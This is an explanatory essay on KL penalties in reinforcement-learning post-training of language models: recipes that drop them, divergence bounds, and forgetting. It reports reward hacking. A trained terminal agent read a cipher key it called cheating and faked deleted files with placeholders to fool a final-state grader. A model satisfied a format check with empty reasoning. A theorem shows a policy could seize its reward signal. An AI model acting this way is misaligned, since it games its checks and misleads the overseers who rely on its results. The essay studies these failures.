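In 2025, several open recipes for mathematical reasoning dropped the penalty, including DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which modify GRPO, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which uses ordinary PPO. As Dymetman summarizes it, the argument behind DAPO and Dr. GRPO is that the penalty is unnecessarily conservative for long chains of reasoning.

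Much larger systems have also set the penalty to zero. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, started from a method with a KL term and removed that term for reasoning tasks "to accelerate RL improvement". The rewards for those tasks were pass/fail judgments in mathematics, science, programming and tool use.

*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Lambert, the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. However, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that the training loss for Kimi K1.5 and K2 contains a log-ratio between the new policy and a recent copy that training keeps updating. This works like the reference resets described earlier, so if every round reached its tilted optimum, the policy would approach the filtered model. But the paper also notes that even minimizing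 the K2 loss exactly may not produce the tilted optimum.

The most direct evidence on the trade-off comes from *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which trained models of 2 to 27 billion parameters as agents that work through a computer's command line. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but gave lower reward than training without one, so the final recipe has β = 0. The paper gives neither the coefficient nor the scores for this comparison, so it's hard to say how much the penalty reduced reward. With no penalty, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks.

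### Reasons to drop the penalty

The case for setting the penalty to zero is strongest when a program can check the answer. The reward then has fewer errors for the penalty to guard against, but the penalty can still slow learning. This slowdown is greater for long reasoning, because the penalty adds up over thousands of tokens.

The reference also takes up memory and computing time. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 9-billion-parameter model needs 18 gigabytes, and one the size of Kimi K3 needs 5.6 terabytes. Computing the penalty also requires running the reference on every response. A team that drops the penalty can still monitor divergence with little compute by saving a sample of responses, along with the policy's token probabilities, and scoring them under the reference later.

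### Reasons to keep it

A penalty is easiest to justify when the reward is learned, because the policy may exploit the reward's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Even then, a penalty isn't the only defense. Wang and colleagues adjust the reward instead, but they still measure KL to decide how much error in the reward model to allow for.

Checkable rewards can be faulty too. Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit their original 14,601 tasks. It judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9% gave away the answer. The team repaired most of the faulty tasks and discarded the rest. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model learned to satisfy a format check with an empty reasoning section. Adding a reward for length sometimes led the model to produce extra pairs of empty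 tags. In such cases, repairing the check is better than relying on a KL penalty, because a penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit may also prevent useful learning.

Some training runs need a penalty to stay stable. The same visual-reasoning paper reports that training collapsed easily without one, and that a β as small as 0.0001 prevented this. The paper adds that the result may be specific to its kind of task. Such a small coefficient would hardly change the ideal policy, so the benefit probably came from its effect on the training process. The k3 estimator may explain this, because it can make the penalty much stronger than one would expect from its coefficient.

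A penalty may also help preserve variety, which matters when users draw many answers and check them. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem 2% of the time. In 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance of finding a correct answer. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer to that problem never succeeds, even if it is more accurate than the reference on average across other problems. Dymetman cites several studies in which training on checkable rewards raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the chance of success over many attempts, sometimes below the original model's. A tiny β is unlikely to prevent this, because it breaks ties only weakly and the toy policy collapsed at β = 0.1.

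One alternative is to train directly toward the filtered model. The usual penalty can't do this, because KL(π‖filtered model) is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer, and language models give almost every response at least a tiny probability. The reversed divergence, KL(filtered model‖π), is finite. Minimizing it means drawing responses from the reference, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. This rewards the policy for covering all the correct answers, but it requires enough correct samples, and collecting them takes many attempts on problems that the reference rarely solves. Dymetman describes later work on divergences between these two, where those closer to the reversed one gave more variety but somewhat lower accuracy.

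### What still restrains the policy

A recipe with β = 0 usually keeps other restraints, most of which limit the difference between the policy being trained and the one that generated the responses. *GLM-5* keeps PPO's clipping and also ignores any token whose probability in the training software is less than half or more than twice its probability in the generation software. *GLM-5* writes this limit as β = 2, but that β is not a KL coefficient.

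Ivison and colleagues use DPPO, which measures the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio. It can exclude a token from the update when the difference exceeds 0.1. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3 but the difference is only 0.002, so the token stays in. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the ratio is only 1.3, but the difference of 0.15 is over the limit. DPPO seemed to limit the extent of collapse compared with GRPO, and drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 also helped.

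These restraints can slow the policy's movement away from the reference, but they don't limit how far it can eventually move. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* notes that PPO's restraint on each update makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. This restraint also seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, though the team couldn't explain why.

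Training also ends long before the policy reaches an optimum. Ivison and colleagues ran 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, tested the model every 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint this way is a form of early stopping, so their results don't show what would happen if training continued without any restraint.

*GLM-5* uses a KL objective in a final training stage after reinforcement learning, to recover skills the model had lost while training on one objective after another. The advantage of each token is log(π_teacher/π), where the teachers are checkpoints from earlier stages. This is the negative of the log-ratio in the KL penalty, with a teacher in place of the reference. There is no task reward, so this stage pulls the policy toward its own earlier versions. A model trained without a KL penalty during reinforcement learning may therefore still have been shaped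 by a KL objective before release.

### Whether the policy is a reward maximizer

At β = 0, the training objective is to maximize expected reward on the training prompts, but the trained policy may not reach that maximum. On about 40% of the prompts that Ivison and colleagues sampled, all 32 attempts failed. Those attempts contributed nothing to the update, so training could not directly improve the policy on those prompts. The trained model still failed most tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

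Nor does it follow that the policy has reward as its goal, in the sense of representing reward internally and choosing actions to get more of it. Alex Turner argued against this inference in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a policy-gradient method, each response changes the parameters in proportion to

(reward − baseline) · ∇log π(response)

The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation produced the response. The model doesn't receive the reward as an input, and the formula doesn't require it to have a concept of reward. A model might solve a programming task out of good habits it has learned, or because it aims to make the program work or to satisfy the tests. If all three motivations produce the same responses on the training prompts, they get the same reward. A KL penalty wouldn't distinguish them either, because it depends only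 on the probabilities of responses.

One reply to Turner's argument is that some systems, such as game-playing programs with a learned model of their environment, do calculate expected reward and search for actions that increase it. The argument applies mainly to methods without such a search, including PPO and GRPO. Another reply is that a capable language model may know how its training works. If the tests are flawed, a model that aims to pass them will outscore one that aims to do the task properly, and training will reinforce that aim. The second reply is stronger for current language models, and it implies that the quality of the tests matters more than the value of β.

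Two failures by the 9-billion-parameter terminal agent show that the question is hard to settle from behavior. In one evaluation task, the agent was supposed to break a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's internal data. It called this cheating in its written reasoning but submitted the answer anyway. In another task, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. It reasoned that the evaluation probably checked only the final state.

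The second case shows that the agent could reason about how someone would grade its work. It doesn't show that reward was the agent's goal, since a goal of appearing to finish the task would explain the behavior equally well. Both attempts scored zero, so the agent also failed to maximize its score. Ivison and colleagues found these cases in a light check and did not compare the agent with a model trained under a penalty, so the cases provide little evidence about the effect of setting β to zero.

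The limit theorem applies only to prompts whose responses have given rewards, so it can't settle the question. If some response attains the highest reward, the theorem establishes which distribution the exact optimum approaches as β shrinks. It doesn't establish that gradient training reaches that distribution, or that a run at exactly β = 0 would end there. Prompts outside the training set have no reward to define an optimum, so the policy's behavior on them depends on how it generalizes. A positive β doesn't guarantee good behavior on those prompts either, because training applies the penalty only to the prompts it uses.

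## Judging from the measured divergence whether a policy still resembles its reference

People who receive a trained model may get a single KL figure with it, such as 10 nats. The figure limits how much any behavior can have changed, though it doesn't identify which behaviors did. This limit is informative at low divergence, but at the divergences reached in long reasoning it allows almost any change, so people have to check the policy's resemblance to its reference in other ways.

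### How common a rare behavior can become

Choose any behavior that a reader can recognize in a response, such as insulting the user. Suppose the reference shows it with probability p and the policy with probability q. The policy's probability for one insulting response is then q times that response's share among all its insults, and the reference's is p times the corresponding share. The log-ratio of such a response therefore splits into two parts:

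log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = log(q/p) + log(policy's share/reference's share)

Responses without the behavior split the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

KL = q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q · KL₁ + (1 − q) · KL₀

where KL₁ is the divergence among responses with the behavior and KL₀ the divergence among those without it. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), on models that learn one task after another, uses the same split with the two policies swapped. KL₁ and KL₀ can't be negative, so

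q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL

A policy reaches this limit if it multiplies the probability of every insulting response by the same factor and changes nothing else about the mix.

If the reference shows a behavior once in a million responses, a policy with a divergence of 1 nat from it can show that behavior up to 9.5% of the time, and one with a divergence of 10 nats up to 76%. At 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million, the policy can show it every time. Even at 0.01 nats, the rate can reach 0.16%, or about 1,600 times in a million responses instead of once.

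The bound also limits how far a common behavior can decline. If the reference refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a policy 1 nat away still refuses at least 64% of them, but at 4.6 nats it may refuse none.

If the reported figure is KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the direction used in the penalty, a policy at 1 nat can produce the one-in-a-million behavior up to 63% of the time, because KL in this direction only weakly penalizes new behavior.

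The same formula, used earlier to check how much KL a rise in success rate accounts for, can also reveal a bad measurement. If a behavior that appeared in one in a million of the reference's responses now appears in half of the policy's, the KL on those prompts is at least 6.2 nats, so a logged value of 2 must be wrong.

KL figures are usually averages over prompts, so the bound applies to how often the behavior appears across the same mix of prompts, not to each prompt separately. If the policy always shows the one-in-a-million behavior on one test prompt in 10,000 and matches the reference on the rest, the average KL can be as low as 0.0014 nats. The average doesn't limit how often the behavior appears on prompts unlike those in the test.

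### Bounds that cover every behavior at once

The two-outcome bound needs an estimate of p. Without one, we can use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any single behavior. Two standard inequalities limit it:

Pinsker: total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

Bretagnolle–Huber: total variation ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

Pinsker's inequality is tighter than the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality below about 1.6 nats. At 1 nat, it allows the probability of some behavior to change by up to 71 percentage points. From 2 nats upward, it allows a change of 100 points, so it sets no limit. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound always stays below 100 points, but at 6 nats it already allows 99.9, so it has little practical value there. For rare behaviors, both are much looser than the two-outcome bound, which at 1 nat allows a behavior with a probability of one in a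 million under the reference to rise by only 9.5 points.

The table lists these limits alongside two other ways to interpret a KL value. The best-of-n column uses the formula from the section on measurement, which is exact only when responses don't repeat or tie. The next two columns give the highest probability the policy can assign to a behavior that the reference shows once in a million responses, and the tighter of the two limits on total variation. The last three columns divide the KL by response length.

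| KL (nats) | Best-of-n with this KL | One-in-a-million behavior, at most | Change in any behavior, at most | Per token, 24 tokens | Per token, 500 tokens | Per token, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 2 | 1.2% | 22 points | 0.0042 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 6 | 9.5% | 71 points | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 54 | 26% | 97 points | 0.125 | 0.006 | 0.0003 |
| 6 | 1,100 | 48% | 99.9 points | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
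| 10 | 60,000 | 76% | 99.998 points | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 1.3 billion | 100% | No practical limit | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 100% | No practical limit | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

### Where measured runs fall

Reports on reasoning models often give KL per token, and the totals per response can be much larger than those of the early experiments. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, one by reinforcement learning and the others by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions. They then measured each copy's divergence from the original model on math problems and on a test of following instructions. The totals below assume 1,000 tokens for a math solution and 500 for the other responses.

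| Run | Reported KL | Nats per response |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks judged by people | 6 and 10 per response of 24 tokens | 6 and 10 |
| de Langis and colleagues, highest final KL they accepted | 20 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics, tested on instructions | 0.019 per token | About 10 |
| The same model, tested on math problems | 0.084 per token | About 84 |
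| Supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, tested on instructions | 0.283 per token | About 140 |
| The same model, tested on math problems | 0.372 per token | About 370 |

The reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning moved less from its reference per token than the 2019 style models did, but on math problems it may have moved eight times as far per response. At a divergence of 84 nats, the two-outcome bound would allow a behavior with a reference probability of one in 10³⁶ to become certain, so it rules out nothing that anyone could test for.

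However, a large total divergence doesn't mean the model changed in every respect. The same model's average score on tasks that need little reasoning rose from 45.7 to 53.2, while the score of the fine-tuned model in the table fell to 29.0.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines where the divergence occurs. It compares the next-token distributions of 32-billion-parameter models before and after reinforcement learning, at every position in the trained models' responses. One model was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and another with SimpleRL, which restrains the policy more tightly. On competition mathematics, the distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and 98% for the SimpleRL model. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions.

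The few changes had a large effect on accuracy. In the experiment, the original model wrote solutions, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two diverged strongly. With the SimpleRL model, substituting about 38 tokens per response, or 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, the trained model's own level. With the DAPO model, substituting about 280 tokens, or 8% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 44%. In the reverse test, putting about 29 of the original model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's solutions lowered accuracy to 8%. The trained model had to run throughout to identify the important positions, so the experiment doesn't show that the original model could have found them by itself.

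These results help explain an apparent conflict with *DAPO* (2025), which drops the penalty on the grounds that a model trained for long reasoning can diverge greatly from its initial version. The figures for the DAPO model imply responses of about 3,600 tokens. If the change behind each of the 280 substituted tokens were as large as the one in the cheerful example, 0.38 nats, the divergence would total 107 nats over the whole response but average only 0.03 nats per token.

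### What it can mean to stay close to the reference

Most reasoning models have hardly moved from their reference when the change is measured per token. This measure is convenient because it doesn't automatically grow with response length, but it hides the Qwen team's finding that the change is concentrated in some tokens. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* warns that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

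A more practical standard is whether someone could get similar results by sampling the reference a reasonable number of times. If so, training has made the behavior more reliable but hasn't given users anything they couldn't already obtain. But comparing the total KL with the best-of-n column above can be very misleading, because the total includes every change in wording. If a reference solves a problem 20% of the time, 11 draws and a reliable checker solve it 91% of the time. A trained policy with the same success rate might be 84 nats away, the same KL as best-of-n with about 10³⁷ draws. It's better to test for the behavior directly, by drawing n responses from the reference and checking whether any of them show it.

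The strictest standard is that the policy does nothing the reference didn't do. Language models give almost every text some probability, so this standard needs a cutoff below which a behavior counts as absent from the reference. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and we want a guarantee that no behavior rarer than that in the reference exceeds 1% in the policy. The two-outcome bound guarantees this only for divergences up to 0.08 nats, and few useful training runs would stay that low. Testing the reference directly would also take about 3 million responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behavior even once.

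Reinforcement learning looks conservative by this last standard when tokens are considered individually. At positions with a large divergence, the trained model's top choice was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. But a sequence of plausible choices can still be extremely unlikely as a whole. If a plan depends on 30 particular choices and the reference makes each one 20% of the time, the reference completes the plan about once in 10²¹ attempts.

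*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), one of the works that reported reward rising in proportion to √KL, proposes this straight line as a different sign. It suggests that along the line, training refocuses the model on things it can already do rather than teaching it new skills. This is reasonable for small changes, since any small, smooth shift in the policy gives such a line, but large changes can give one too. If rewards are normally distributed under the reference, the optimal policy is still on the line at 50 nats, where its average reward is one that the reference would exceed about once in 10²³ responses.

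*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers the hope that a KL penalty might keep a pretrained language model a predictor of text, conditioned on some extra evidence, such as that a person would approve of the response. Without the penalty, training might turn the model into a system that pursues a goal. The Bayesian reading of the tilted optimum supports the hope to some extent, since the optimum is exactly the reference conditioned on a judge's acceptance.

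The measured KL can't confirm that a policy still resembles its reference. We could reproduce any policy whose probabilities never exceed some fixed multiple of the reference's by sampling from the reference and accepting each response with a suitable probability. In that sense, nearly every trained policy is the reference conditioned on something. The resemblance depends on whether that condition is a natural piece of evidence or an elaborate rule that describes a different agent, and two policies with the same KL can differ in this way. Even natural evidence can be so improbable that no one has tested the reference's predictions given that evidence.

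### When the reference only imitates the people we trust

Developers often trust a reference because it imitates human writing. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that a policy kept close to such a reference may still behave unlike the people the reference imitates.

KL divergences don't add up as distances do, so a policy can stay fairly close to an accurate imitator of people and still diverge infinitely from the people themselves. Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times. The divergence of the people from the imitator, which is the measure used in training, is only 0.001 nats. A policy about 5 nats from the imitator can take the action 80% of the time, yet its divergence from the people is infinite. This can happen because training penalizes an imitator heavily for missing what people do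 but only lightly for giving a little probability to what they never do, and reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which predicts using a weighted mixture of every computer program that could have produced the human actions so far. Shorter programs get more weight.

1. Choose an event that has never happened. For each program in the mixture, there is a variant that acts the same until the event and then follows a policy earning nearly the highest possible reward.
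2. The variant is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which describe the event, the reward function and the level of reward to reach. Each extra bit halves its initial weight.
3. Before the event, a program and its variant make identical predictions, so no amount of earlier data can favor one over the other.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its prediction to the near-optimal policy. Following that policy costs at most Δ · ln 2 nats, however long it continues.

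With Δ = 100 bits, the KL divergence is at most 69 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. If near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal, a KL budget larger than this can't rule it out, even if no person in the data would ever do it. More data helps very little, because it only makes simple events that have never happened scarcer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

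Limiting total variation instead of KL divergence isn't clearly better, because the best policy under that limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize reward, even if the reference is a perfect imitator. A KL limit at least keeps an action impossible if the reference gives it zero probability.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation of 256 tokens. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference. The reward was a small classifier's score for how positive each reply was. A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, so the team built a policy network that couldn't exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

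With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the transcript. With 10 nats, it managed the same strategy only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and over the 20-nat agent in 89%.

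Ten nats correspond to one sample in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, though they didn't measure how often this happens. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

Lengthening the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed lowered the KL per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though one might expect a lower KL per token to make the agent look more normal. The paper therefore advises developers to watch the total divergence.

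The experiment supports the general worry more strongly than it supports the theorem. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal imitator is unrealistic, and that the theorem requires a strategy that is simple because it is optimal, which their agent's was not. The agent may also have exploited language models' tendency to continue any pattern that has already repeated several times, rather than the caution of a good Bayesian. Either way, a modest KL budget was enough to move the imitator into behavior that its training data probably lacked. The concern is smaller for developers whose reference is a thoroughly tested chat model, although tests can't cover events that have never happened.

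The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it. If the set contains the true model, this probability is never higher than the person's own, so a policy's divergence from the person can't exceed its divergence from the imitator. When the models disagree, the lowest probabilities sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

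### Whether the policy keeps its old skills

A policy can also stop resembling its reference by losing abilities that training never targeted. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reached the same performance on the new task. The paper proposed that KL divergence explains the difference, because a model that diverges further from the original on the new task's prompts forgets more elsewhere.

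The strongest evidence comes from a small image classifier trained on pictures of digits and clothing, then taught to label digits only as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture, so many different policies were correct. A quadratic curve in KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the penalty's direction, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The penalty's own direction explained 93%, total variation distance 80%, and measures of change in the weights 58% or less. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

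The team also calculated which correct labels were closest in KL to the original classifier's answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This result supports the idea that the final distribution matters more than the training method, at least in the small network.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealized conditions and with right-or-wrong rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy closest to the starting point. In the adjustable-logits example from the section on setting the penalty to zero, plain gradient steps instead moved toward the single most common correct answer.

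Later tests on language models found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between KL and forgetting across its models and tasks was only 0.52, which corresponds to 27% of the variation. In some pairs of runs, the model with the higher KL forgot less. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on arithmetic puzzles reached a KL of 70.6 and lost nothing on other tasks, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points.

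*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the idea on methods for teaching a model new facts. Runs with higher KL showed more forgetting on one dataset, but the relationship was often reversed on the other, which was biomedical. Neither result is firm, because there were only six runs for each combination of model and task.

Evidence is also mixed on whether a KL penalty helps preserve old skills, as it should if a low KL on the new task protects them. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO at β = 0.05 and β = 0 and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on responses from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning kept most of that advantage when it used responses the model generated at the start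 of each pass through the data.

Other explanations of forgetting don't depend on measured KL. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026), supervised training makes a simple linear model forget because the model also fits the style of the examples, even when every example is correct. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that fitting only new data drives the probability of old behavior to zero in its model, while reinforcement learning toward a target that includes the old behavior preserves it. Because that target already includes the old behavior, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward would preserve it.

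The most direct challenge comes from Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models that take images and text as input on five tasks in a row, and the models forgot a great deal. Without a penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 59.3% just after learning each task and 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With a KL penalty on the current task's prompts, the figures were 58.7% and 52.2%. Across model sizes, the penalty consistently reduced learning but didn't reliably improve final accuracy.

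Luo and colleagues argue that the penalty uses the wrong prompts, because a model can stay close to its reference on today's task while changing on yesterday's. They prove that if scores on the old task range from 0 to 1, the loss in average score is at most

√(response length × average KL per token / 2)

where the KL runs from the old policy to the new one, on the old task's prompts and along the old policy's responses. This is Pinsker's inequality again, so it soon stops being useful. For 1,000-token responses, 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss to 22 points, but 0.002 allows a loss of 100.

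The paper's own method doesn't need the old prompts. It identifies the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks and penalizes further movement in them. Its final accuracy was 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for a similar algorithm without this penalty, and its KL on old tasks was much lower. When judging a finished model, KL measured on prompts from the tasks that matter is more informative than the figure in the training log. But at the divergences typical of reasoning models, even that measurement can't guarantee that a skill survived, so it's also necessary to test the skill itself.
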